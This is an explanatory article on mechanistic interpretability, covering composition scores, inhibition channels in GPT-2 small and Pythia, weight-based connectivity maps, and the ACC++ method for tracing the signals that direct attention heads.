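Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160m, where path patching identified one S-inhibition head, 6.6, which affects mover head 9.5. A single piece, 6.6.2, dominated its signal. They could transfer this piece from the final model to earlier versions because EleutherAI had released copies of the model saved during training. In those versions, adding the piece to head 6.6 strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

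### Moving along a channel

Deleting a piece shows that it matters, but not what information it carries. Because each piece writes along one line, an experimenter can set its output to any point on that line and observe the effect. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that 8.10.1 writes, using 200 IOI sentences, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first.

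Head 9.9 avoided the first name at one end of the line and the second name at the other. This happened whichever name was repeated, so the intervention improved the model's choice in half the sentences and worsened it in the other half. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained nothing from the sentence, not even the names or the places 8.10 attended to, so the effect must come from a signal about position alone. Random heads and pieces with other functions didn't produce it.

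On normal inputs, the activations along the inhibition directions have opposite signs depending on which name the model should avoid, a pattern that an artificial pathway would not show. The experimenters therefore varied something that already varies in the model, although their largest multiples may have gone beyond its normal range.

They ran a similar test on the duplicate-token channel. They added vectors from the plane of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads. This too changed which name head 9.9 avoided. They moved along a diagonal of the plane, so the result doesn't show that the channel needs two dimensions. The model may use one direction that lies between the two pieces.

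### How large the effect on the answer is

These experiments measured the attention of one name mover, which doesn't necessarily determine the model's answer. Merullo and colleagues therefore also swapped the values in the inhibition channel between minimally different sentences and measured the output. The swap removed almost all of the difference between the logits of the two names (an FLDD of 97.5%). In 35% of cases, the model switched to the repeated name.

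For comparison, they quote figures from Makelov and colleagues, including a "baseline" with an FLDD of −8% and no changed answers. That figure comes from replacing the whole activation of the MLP in layer 8, which contributes little to the circuit. It is a poor baseline for the S-inhibition heads, because almost any effective intervention on those heads would exceed it. Other figures from the same experiments are more informative:

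| Part replaced | FLDD | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Inhibition channel, found from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| Stream direction from the name movers' attention gradient | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction learned by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Merullo and colleagues describe the direction with an FLDD of 111.5% as the result of direct optimisation, but the direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised for the task is in the last row. The inhibition channel has a smaller effect than either direction, but it wasn't fitted to the model's answers, so its effect can't come from a search that combined unrelated directions.

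In the closest comparable experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the entire output of all four S-inhibition heads. Reversing the position of the repeated name reduced the correct name's average margin by about 128%. The inhibition channel produces roughly three quarters of that reduction with a few directions. This fraction is approximate because the two experiments used different sentences.

### Searching for unknown connections

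The same scores can suggest connections that nobody has studied. As a first test, Merullo and colleagues scored the links between 7.9.6 and all other heads. Judging by eye, they found that the members of the IOI circuit stood out more clearly than they did with whole-head scores.

They then looked for other heads that might control where 9.9 attends and found high-scoring pieces in heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3. One piece, 8.3.0, scored higher with 9.9 than any piece of the S-inhibition heads.

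On text from the web, head 8.3 often attended to a word that could plausibly come next. To test this, the researchers wrote 84 pairs of short texts in which a noun did or didn't suit a later verb. For example, "pork" suits "I see the pork. I am eating" but not "I see the pork. I am drinking". On average, about 35% of the head's attention went to the noun when it suited the verb, and about 5% when it didn't. The head doesn't copy words itself. In the test Wang and colleagues used for name movers, it scored 0%, while head 9.9 scored 100%.

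These results suggest that 8.3 marks relevant words for 9.9 to copy, but the causal evidence is weak. The researchers added −1,000 times the output direction of 8.3.0 to the stream. On average, 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had selected rose from 9% to 12%, though the effect varied across examples. Deleting 8.3.0 lowered the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that multi-token phrases may explain some of the inconsistency. In "the corridor", head 8.3 attends to "corridor", while 9.9 would have to attend to "the" first to copy the phrase. Even so, the piece with the highest score had the least convincing effect, which is a good reason to treat composition scores as a list of candidates.

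### The Laundry List task

In ordinary text, the S-inhibition heads are most active where the model should avoid repeating itself, especially in lists. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already named. Merullo and colleagues devised the Laundry List task to test whether the same channel can distinguish more than two positions.

Each prompt lists some objects to buy and then names all but one of them in a different order. A prompt might begin "Today, I need to buy a pencil, a cup and a leash" and continue "First, I will buy the leash, then the pencil, and then the". The correct next word is "cup". The researchers drew from 22 objects and made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

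GPT-2 small gave the right answer for 64% of three-object lists and only about half of four-object lists. It was strongly biased towards the last object in the list. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also became less accurate as lists got longer, but more slowly. Pythia-6.9B did well on lists of up to about ten objects.

With more than two objects, moving along a single inhibition direction wasn't enough to select each one. Name mover 9.9 attended to either the first or the last object, and the middle objects shared a small range along that direction. So the researchers combined three directions, one from each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. (The paper labels the last one 8.6.10, apparently a slip for a piece of 8.10.) They left out head 7.3 because its top piece had the least effect on inhibition.

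They set each direction to values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, which gives 21 × 21 × 21 = 9,261 combinations. For each combination, they ran all the prompts of a given length and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most on average.

The three-dimensional space had an orderly structure. One region made head 9.9 attend to the first object and another to the last, and each additional object had its own wedge between them. The wedges shrank as the lists grew and began to fragment at about nine or ten objects, though the map for eight objects already had some irregularities.

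Merullo and colleagues think this crowding helps explain why the model fails on long lists. In another experiment, they chose a point in the region for the correct object's position and set the values along the three directions to match it. Accuracy on three-object lists rose from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists it reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four objects.

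To choose that point, the experimenter has to know the correct object's position in the list. If the answer is "cup", the intervention in effect steers the name mover toward copying the second object. The gain therefore shows how well the rest of the model uses a correct position signal once the experimenter supplies it. The model has not become better at working out which object is missing.

On this interpretation, the errors have two sources. With three objects, supplying the correct position removes about 60% of the mistakes, so the model must often fail to put the right signal in the channel. Crowding can't explain these failures, because the regions are still large and intact. With eight objects, the model gets about half the prompts wrong even when given the correct position. This is consistent with limited channel capacity, though errors could also arise elsewhere, such as in other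 heads that promote the last object.

### Position signals in larger models

Later work on larger models found a similar weakness in the middle of lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They wanted to know how a model retrieves one item from a group it has read about, and designed pairs of prompts for which three possible methods lead to different answers:

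| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last token's residual stream from the source into the base, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. If the stream holds the position "second", the model should answer "jam". If it holds the name "Ann", the model should look up Ann in the base and answer "ale". If it holds a direct pointer to the source's answer, the model should answer "pie".

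In lists of 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from neighbouring positions. The models compensated by relying more on the name and the direct pointer. A causal model that combines all three methods showed 95% agreement with the language models' predicted probabilities.

GPT-2 small is therefore not the only model that blurs positions in the middle of a list. But an account based on position alone, like the one for the Laundry List task, would leave out much of what these larger models do. The experiments replaced whole vectors, so they don't show whether the position signal in these models occupies a few directions, as it seems to in GPT-2 small.

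### Limits of the approach

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on earlier work. They knew from the IOI circuit which heads to compare and what each one does, so they could recognise an outlier as an inhibition signal. They couldn't have interpreted it from the scores alone, as the long investigation of 8.3.0 illustrates. They also analysed only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m. A larger model might use wider channels or spread a signal over more heads, which would make single pieces harder to pick out.

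The way a model handles position can also prevent the calculation. GPT-2 adds information about position to the embedding, so the same QK matrix applies to every pair of tokens. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position. Apart from the scaling factor, the attention score becomes

score(i, j) = x_i W_Q R(i − j) W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ

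where R(i − j) is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The matrix between x_i and x_j is then different for every distance, so there is no single QK matrix to use in the composition score.

Rotary embeddings affect query and key composition but not value composition, which uses only OV matrices. Merullo and colleagues could therefore calculate that induction head 4.11 in Pythia-160m has a strong value link to 6.6.2, even though the model uses rotary embeddings. For query and key composition, they suggest scoring the query and key matrices separately, but they didn't try this. Later methods avoid the problem by tracing signals on single prompts.

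## Mapping every connection from the weights

Merullo and colleagues knew from the IOI circuit which heads to compare. Wang (not the Wang who led the IOI study) instead scores every pair of components first, then looks for known circuits among the results. The map covers seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, the similar GPT-Neo-125M, and three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The writers in this map are the heads, MLP neurons and embeddings, and the readers are the heads, MLP neurons and unembedding matrix. Each neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, so the composition score of two neurons is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. GPT-2 small has about 633 million pairs in which the writer comes before the reader, and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion. Wang rearranges the matrix products so that one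 consumer graphics card can score all the pairs in 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

For the Pythia models, Wang multiplies the query and key matrices directly. This leaves out the rotation that the models' position embeddings apply, so strictly speaking, the query and key scores describe only a token attending to itself.

### What unrelated components would score

To interpret a score, we need to know what two unrelated components would get. Wang imagines rotating one component's directions at random while keeping its singular values. In a space of 768 dimensions, the squared cosines between any direction and 768 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction's squared cosine with any one axis averages 1/768. The squared composition score is a weighted average of these squared cosines, so its expected value is also 1/768, or 0.0013, which corresponds to an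 unsquared score of about 0.036. For both heads and neurons, the expected squared score in a stream of d dimensions is 1/d.

The singular values affect only how widely the score varies around that level. The score of two neurons depends on one angle and varies a lot, while the score of two heads averages over thousands of angles and varies little. Wang therefore standardises each score:

z = (C² − 1/d) / standard deviation of C² over random rotations

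A small overlap can give a large z. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each have 64 equal singular values. The standard deviation of C² is then about 0.000026, so z reaches 2 when C rises from 0.0361 to 0.0368. A single shared direction would raise C only to 0.039 but give a z of about 9.

### Most pairs of heads are far from chance

The table gives the share of head pairs with z of at least 2, followed by the share with z of −2 or less.

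| Model | Query composition | Key composition | Value composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 61% / 27% | 55% / 34% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 70% / 15% | 63% / 23% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-160m | 65% / 16% | 50% / 27% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50% / 10% | 84% / 4% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three routes, 70–89% of each model's head pairs score at least two standard deviations above or below chance. In models with random weights, only 2–3% score that far above chance, and another 2–3% that far below. Wang calls the low-scoring pairs avoidant, because the later head reads less of the earlier head's output than it would if the two heads were oriented at random. Avoidance is most common in value composition, and Wang leaves the reason open.

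High scores appeared early in training. After 1,000 steps, 61% of key-composition pairs in Pythia-160m were already above chance and none were below. Most of the avoidance developed later. In value composition, the share of avoidant pairs rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% by the end of training.

These figures show that training orients heads relative to each other, but they are weak evidence that any particular pair communicates. If most heads mainly use the same subspace of the residual stream, most pairs will overlap more than random pairs do, even without a dedicated link between them.

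For neurons, by contrast, nearly all of GPT-2 small's 623 million pairs have cosines about as large as chance would produce. But 140,927 pairs have a cosine above 0.2, compared with about 14 expected from random directions, including 2,066 with a cosine of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of these closely aligned neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so at least some of the links probably carry information.

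### A community of 30 heads

In GPT-2 small, 47% of the candidate links between heads exceed the random-rotation baseline by two standard deviations. To graph only the strongest links, Wang uses a stricter second baseline, taken from the trained model itself. Wang groups the links by route and by the number of layers between the two heads, then finds the median score and typical spread in each group. A link enters the graph only if it stands out from its group, with a threshold meant to keep false selections to 5%. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidates passed.

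A standard clustering algorithm then divided the 133 connected heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads, previous-token head 4.11, and two of the three IOI name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. The induction heads and these two name movers were grouped together in all ten runs with different random seeds. The algorithm used only the weights, but the community's label relies on Wang's identification of the induction heads from their attention patterns on repeated text.

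To test whether this community performs induction, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The average loss (the negative natural logarithm of the correct token's probability, measured in nats) was 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the copy, so copying reduced the loss by 12.40 nats. Wang then froze groups of heads by replacing each head's output with its average, which removed its dependence on the input. As controls, Wang froze random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the group being tested.

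| Heads frozen | Number | Copying gain lost | Median loss for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| All but the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Freezing the whole community raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats, so the damage was fairly specific to copying.

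The row for 25 heads is the most surprising. Freezing head 4.11 alone or the other 24 heads alone does little damage, but freezing all 25 removes nearly three quarters of the model's copying gain, even though all five induction heads are still running. Wang concludes that the community contains redundant machinery. Several heads can probably supply the information about the previous token that induction heads need, so either 4.11 or its substitutes are enough. If so, the 25 heads needn't copy anything themselves. Recording where the induction heads attend while the other 25 are frozen would test this explanation.

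### Does induction belong to single heads?

The five induction heads account for most of the copying in GPT-2 small, which broadly fits the view of He and colleagues that induction happens mostly in individual heads. GPT-2 medium fits this view much less well. Freezing its five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% of the copying gain, while freezing a community of 47 heads removed 93.4%, compared with 2.0% for the controls. A head can therefore have the attention pattern of an induction head without being necessary for copying.

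Removing one head at a time also understates the importance of backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by how much they matter to IOI and checks where eight known backup heads fall in the ranking. Backup heads outranked non-backup heads about 60% of the time when heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone, compared with 50% by chance. They did so 94% of the time when heads were ranked by how much more each one mattered after the three name movers were removed.

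The evidence from larger models is less clear because their communities are so big. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Freezing it removed 97.1% of the copying gain, but freezing controls matched by layer removed 90.5%, since half of their heads had to come from the community. Freezing controls drawn only from outside the community removed 2.9%, though they weren't matched by layer. In GPT-Neo-125M, freezing random sets from outside the community removed 63.5%, so Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

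Thirty heads are about a fifth of the heads in GPT-2 small, and the experiment doesn't identify the smallest set that would be enough. We can say that the community contains most of the machinery for copying. We can't conclude that the community is the unit that holds a variable such as "the token that came next last time", because freezing heads shows that they are needed but not what information they carry.

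*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) instead groups heads that are active together. In OLMo 1B, an open model, it finds five heads in the first layer that mostly attend to their own token. Removing them raised the loss on a copying task by 1.85 nats, slightly more than removing all 16 heads in that layer (1.78). Heads that do the same job at the same time can be in the same layer, whereas Wang's links always join an earlier layer to a later one, so the two methods may find different groups.

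The map also ranks neurons by how strongly they write to the induction heads. In GPT-2 small, freezing the top 100 removed less than 1% of the copying gain, while freezing the top 1,000 (2.7% of all neurons) removed 19.5%. Freezing matched random neurons removed 0.1%. The weights identified a relevant population here, though no small group within it was essential.

### Two directions shared by the whole model

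Wang also uses the scores to look for directions of the stream that many components share. For a direction v, the method adds up the squared scores between v and every matrix X through which a head reads or writes, along with the embedding and unembedding matrices:

total(v) = Σ ‖Xᵀv‖² / ‖X‖², summed over all matrices X

Dividing by ‖X‖² gives every matrix equal weight. The directions with the highest totals, each perpendicular to the ones before it, are the eigenvectors of a 768 × 768 matrix in GPT-2 small. From the top ten, Wang selects the two most strongly linked to position relative to token identity, because an induction head has to find the place just after an earlier occurrence of the current token. In Pythia-160m, deleting the selected pair removed 95.8% of the copying gain, compared with 46% for the two directions with the highest totals.

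GPT-2's weights include the position embeddings needed for this step. Pythia has no position embedding matrix, so Wang estimates one by running the model on random tokens and averaging the residual stream at each position. The selection for Pythia therefore depends partly on activations.

Wang deletes the pair by removing the stream's projection onto both directions before every layer and before the unembedding. The table compares this with deleting the two main directions of the positional matrix, and with deleting the two directions along which the stream varies most on ordinary text. Each cell gives the share of the copying gain lost and the rise in loss, in nats, on ordinary text.

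| Model | Selected pair | Main positional directions | Main activation directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, 1.6 | 31.3%, 0.4 | 87.4%, 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, 3.4 | 2.3%, 0.1 | 88.5%, 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, 1.3 | 2.0%, 0.0 | 86.6%, 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, 8.1 | 32.1%, 4.2 | 42.0%, 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, 9.7 | 87.9%, 6.5 | 78.0%, 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, 8.6 | 68.1%, 9.3 | 84.5%, 8.2 |

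Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the copying gain in these six models. Wang leaves out GPT-Neo-125M because deleting two random directions there removed 60–98%. The selected directions are clearly important, since deleting them removes most of the copying in each of the six models.

They are much less clearly specific to copying. Even the smallest rise in the first column, 1.3 nats, means that the probability of the correct token falls to about a quarter of its previous value on a typical token. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models, whose loss rises by 8 to 10 nats, can hardly predict ordinary text after the deletion. In Pythia-2.8B, selecting directions from the whole map gave no advantage, since the main positional directions removed slightly more of the copying gain and did less damage to ordinary text.

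The evidence for some specificity is strongest in GPT-2 small and large, where deleting the selected pair removed about as much copying as deleting the main activation directions, with less than half the harm to performance on ordinary text. Wang also notes that the loss on the first, random block hardly changed in these two models. But random tokens are unpredictable anyway, so the loss on that block can't measure how much knowledge of language the model has lost. In GPT-2 small, freezing the community of 30 heads was more selective than deleting the pair, removing slightly more of the copying gain with about a third of the harm.

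If the two directions carry position, removing them could disrupt every computation that depends on word order, including copying. An interchange intervention, which would replace their values at one token with those from another position, would be more informative. If this made the induction heads attend to a different, predictable position, it would show what the directions contribute to copying.

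### Ignoring the singular values

Yamagiwa and colleagues avoid the composition score's bias towards large singular values with the projection kernel, which measures only how far the 64-dimensional subspace that one head writes overlaps with the one that another reads:

PK = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ₆₄

The angles θ come from pairing the closest directions of the two subspaces, then the next closest, and so on. If the subspaces share ten dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, the score is 10. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score an average of 64²/768, or about 5.3.

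To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads and checked how early the 36 heads with known roles related to IOI appeared. They summarised each ranking by its average precision, which would be about 0.25 for a random order because 36 of the 144 heads count as hits. The projection kernel scored 0.395, while the composition score was barely above chance at 0.265. The projection kernel also did better in two other small models. For value composition, however, two general-purpose similarity measures beat both. Some links that path patching had found in the IOI circuit were missing even from the 30 highest-scoring pairs for each route.

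The two scores rank links similarly across all pairs in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selection causes part of this drop, because a pair that qualifies on one score needn't be high on the other. Still, Wang's graph keeps just under 4% of the candidate links, so the choice of score could change which links it includes.

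Both choices are reasonable. The projection kernel counts directions with tiny singular values in full, even though a head passes almost nothing along them. But the composition score treats all inputs to the earlier head as equally likely, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note. Real activations heavily favour some directions, so a large singular value doesn't guarantee a large signal either.

The projection kernel led to a new observation about head 4.7, which reads from subspaces that many earlier heads write to and writes to subspaces that many later heads read from. The head attends mostly to its own position, so it may relay information from earlier heads to later ones. The head's importance is uncertain because the residual stream already carries that information forward.

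### Permitted channels and actual traffic

Wang describes the map as one of potential connectivity, meaning that a high score shows that one component could affect another, not that it does so on a given input.

Alignment in the weights partly predicts how strongly later units respond to a neuron. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied those neurons' activations and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed. Units whose reading directions were closer to what the neurons write tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The alignment predicted how the responses ranked in strength, but not their exact size or sign. Of the 68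 units with a reliable response, 52 counteracted the neurons and 16 reinforced them.

A component's contribution also depends on when it is active. Oskin (2026) finds in *Through the Looking Glass* that this matters about as much as the weights for identifying which tokens a component promotes. The composition score between S-inhibition head 8.6 and name mover 9.9 is the same for every prompt, whether or not a name occurs twice, so finding out what passes between them on a particular prompt requires the activations.

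## Tracing the signals that direct attention on one prompt

On an IOI prompt, something in the residual stream makes name mover 9.9 attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Between 2024 and 2026, Gabriel Franco, Mark Crovella and their colleagues at Boston University developed a method for identifying that signal. The method uses the weights to list the directions that a head can respond to, and the activations to find which earlier components wrote along those directions on that prompt.

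### A few terms of the attention score

SVD splits a head's QK matrix into at most 64 pieces, so the attention score is a sum of at most 64 terms:

score(i, j) = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j) / √64

The query token i might attend to the key token j. Term k is large only if the query token has a large component along u_k and the key token has a large one along v_k.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella computed these terms for GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts, whenever a head gave more than half of its attention to one token. They treated the largest set of terms that summed to zero or less as noise and kept the rest. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. Few terms remained on ordinary text, too.

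The number of terms each head uses fits its task. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses a single term because it only has to detect that two tokens are adjacent, though it probably needs many more directions to pass on information from the previous token. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses a broad set of terms because it has to compare whole tokens.

The low counts are weaker evidence of sparsity than they seem, because positive and negative terms cancel. If the 64 terms were random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their total could easily be 8. The four or five largest terms would typically reach that total on their own, even though the terms aren't sparse. Stronger evidence is that heads such as 8.6 use much the same terms across prompts, and a different set when they aren't attending strongly.

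Filtering by these directions also helps identify the sender. Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head contributed to the queries of name movers 9.9 and 10.0. Many heads seemed important when they used all 64 directions, but S-inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both name movers when they used only the selected ones. They then traced connections back from the three name movers. Of the heads on the most frequent connections, 52% belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues found, and these made up 69% of that circuit.

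To test the connections, they subtracted a signal from the stream or added a second copy of it. Subtracting it usually reduced the model's preference for the correct name and adding it usually increased that preference, even though the altered vectors generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the originals.

### What caused this head to attend to this token?

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) turned this into a general problem they call attention-causal communication (ACC). Given a head that attends to a particular token, the task is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

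The softmax makes this difficult, because attention to one token depends on the scores of all the others. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on the same work, Franco and Crovella replace attention with a simpler quantity:

relative attention to s = score of s − average score of the other tokens

Relative attention is positive whenever the head gives token s more than an equal share of its attention. Because relative attention is linear, it can be divided exactly among singular directions and then among components. The method first selects the smallest set of directions whose terms add up to the whole relative attention, and then the smallest set of components that accounts for the relative attention within those directions.

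Attention sinks are tokens, often the first in the text, that attract attention from heads with no useful information to move. Franco and Crovella traced these sinks to low-dimensional "control signals" and reported a surprising degree of coordination across heads.

However, the linear substitute can let a component into the circuit that had no real effect. If "store" already gets almost no attention, lowering its score further raises the attention to "Mary" relative to "store" but hardly changes the actual attention.

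### How ACC++ works

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, corrected this in a revised method, ACC++. It works with the softmax itself, and it considers each combination of a component and a direction separately instead of choosing the directions first. For the query token, the steps are:

1. Choose a head and a token that it attends to strongly.
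2. Split the residual stream at the query token into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each singular direction u_k. For head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the embedding, 108 heads and 9 MLPs give 118 × 64 = 7,552 pieces.
4. Calculate how much each piece adds to the score of every token the head could attend to.
5. Rank the pieces by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
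6. Remove pieces in that order, recalculating the attention each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the signals.
7. Repeat the search for the key side, using the directions v_k.
8. Move to the heads that wrote the signals, and explain in the same way why they attended where they did.

The trace starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and ends when no attention is left to explain. On the key side, a removal applies to every token the head could attend to, because these tokens compete for its attention.

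Integrated gradients, the ranking method in step 5, multiplies all the scores by a number t that rises from 0 to 1, and adds up each piece's effect on the attention along the way:

attribution of piece i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) [C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)] dt

C_ij is what piece i adds to the score of token j, after division by √64. The attended token is s, and p_j(t) is the attention to token j when all scores are multiplied by t. The bracket compares what the piece adds to the score of s with the attention-weighted average of what it adds to the scores of all tokens. The attributions add up to the head's attention to s minus the attention s would get if all tokens received equal shares.

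The threshold is k/d, where d is the number of tokens the head could attend to. Franco and colleagues chose k between 1.5 and 2.5 after looking at how attention weights are distributed. They used 2.5 for the main IOI experiments, so with 15 tokens the attention has to fall below 0.17.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and a head has two singular directions on the query side, u_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and u_2 = (0.8, −0.6). Two earlier heads have written to the query token. Head A wrote (1.4, 0.2), whose dot products with u_1 and u_2 are both 1. Head B wrote (0.3, 0.4), whose dot products with u_1 and u_2 are 0.5 and 0.

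The head can attend to "Mary", "John" or "store". Suppose that one unit along u_1 adds 2 to the score of "Mary" and nothing to the others, while one unit along u_2 adds 3 to all three scores. The pieces are then:

| Piece | Mary | John | store | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, direction 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.384 |
| Head A, direction 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Head B, direction 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.192 |
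| Head B, direction 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.576 |

The softmax of (6, 3, 3) gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.909. An equal share would be 0.333, and the difference, 0.576, is the total attribution. The second piece adds more to the score of "Mary" than any other piece does, but it has no effect on attention because it adds the same amount to the scores of "John" and "store".

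With k = 1.5 and three tokens, the threshold is 0.5. Removing the first piece leaves scores of (4, 3, 3) and an attention weight of 0.58, still above the threshold. Removing the next piece in the ranking, head B's along direction 1, leaves scores of (3, 3, 3) and a weight of 0.33, so the search stops. Both heads contributed to the attention along direction 1.

### Biases and rotary embeddings

The score is more complicated in real models because GPT-2 adds a fixed bias to each query and key, Gemma-2 uses rotary position embeddings, and Pythia does both. Merullo and colleagues had been unable to calculate query and key composition scores in Pythia because of its rotary embeddings.

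ACC++ keeps the QK matrix fixed and changes the token vectors instead. Let W_Q⁺ be the pseudoinverse of the query matrix, for which W_Q⁺ W_Q is the identity. The adjusted query token is

x_i′ = (x_i + b_Q W_Q⁺) W_Q R_i W_Q⁺

where b_Q is the bias and R_i the rotation for position i. Multiplying by W_Q gives (x_i W_Q + b_Q) R_i, which is exactly the query that the model computes. A similar adjustment works for the key token. One SVD per head is then enough for all positions. The method needs query and key matrices that can be inverted in this way without large numerical errors, and Franco and colleagues checked that this holds in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

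In models with rotary embeddings, the singular directions apply to the adjusted vectors, so a given singular direction corresponds to a different direction in the actual residual stream at each position. It isn't a fixed channel like the ones in GPT-2.

### Smaller graphs

Franco and colleagues compared the two versions of the method on three standard tasks. Each node in a graph is a component at a particular token, and each edge is a signal. The table gives averages per prompt:

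| Task | Model | ACC nodes / edges | ACC++ nodes / edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 / 7,086 | 87 / 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 / 639 | 85 / 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 / 354 | 76 / 147 |
| Gender pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 / 806 | 8 / 7 |
| Gender pronouns | GPT-2 small | 114 / 263 | 27 / 28 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 176 / 594 | 45 / 81 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-160M | 78 / 177 | 43 / 88 |

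The smaller graphs agree about as well as the older, larger ones with circuits that other researchers had found by patching, so most of the edges in the older graphs were unnecessary for explaining the attention. A patient reader can also follow a graph with 215 edges, but hardly one with 7,086.

Most signals use only one singular direction. Each signal is one component's contribution to one head's attention, so a head may still respond to several directions in total. The procedure also tends to keep the count low, because it stops as soon as attention falls below the threshold and leaves any weaker contributions in place. Still, removing or boosting the selected signals changed the model's IOI performance more than doing the same with random signals, so the selected directions matter to the task.

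### Describing the signals in words

A direction that makes a head attend somewhere still has to be interpreted. To describe the signals from 100 IOI prompts, Franco and colleagues searched 10,000 documents for pairs of tokens that activate a signal on both the query and the key side. A language model wrote a short description of each signal from its 40 strongest examples. A second model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those examples and 20 random ones, with no labels to distinguish them.

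A signal passed if the second model accepted the description significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones. The pass rate was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The test sets a low bar, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge. In GPT-2 small, the median scores correspond to a judge that accepts about 17 of the 20 strong examples but also about 8 of the 20 random ones. Median accuracy was 0.70 in GPT-2 small and 0.60 in Gemma-2 2B. Guessing would give 0.50, and Franco and colleagues quote 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features. The results show that many signals respond to some recognisable pattern, but individual descriptions can be vague or wrong.

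On the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", S-inhibition head 8.6 sends name mover 9.9 a signal described as "the second element in a parallel pair or sequence". The signal's strongest examples include computer code in which "a2" follows "a1" or "ballY" follows "ballX". These examples contain no people or gifts, which supports the earlier evidence that this channel carries position.

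### Different circuits for different prompts

Most circuit studies average over many prompts. ACC++ needs one run of the model per prompt and about 5–10 seconds of tracing in GPT-2 small, so Franco and colleagues could trace 3,000 IOI prompts separately and compare the results. The prompts had 15 wordings and two orders of the names. The correct name comes first in the ABBA order, as in "Mary and John … John … Mary", and second in the BABA order.

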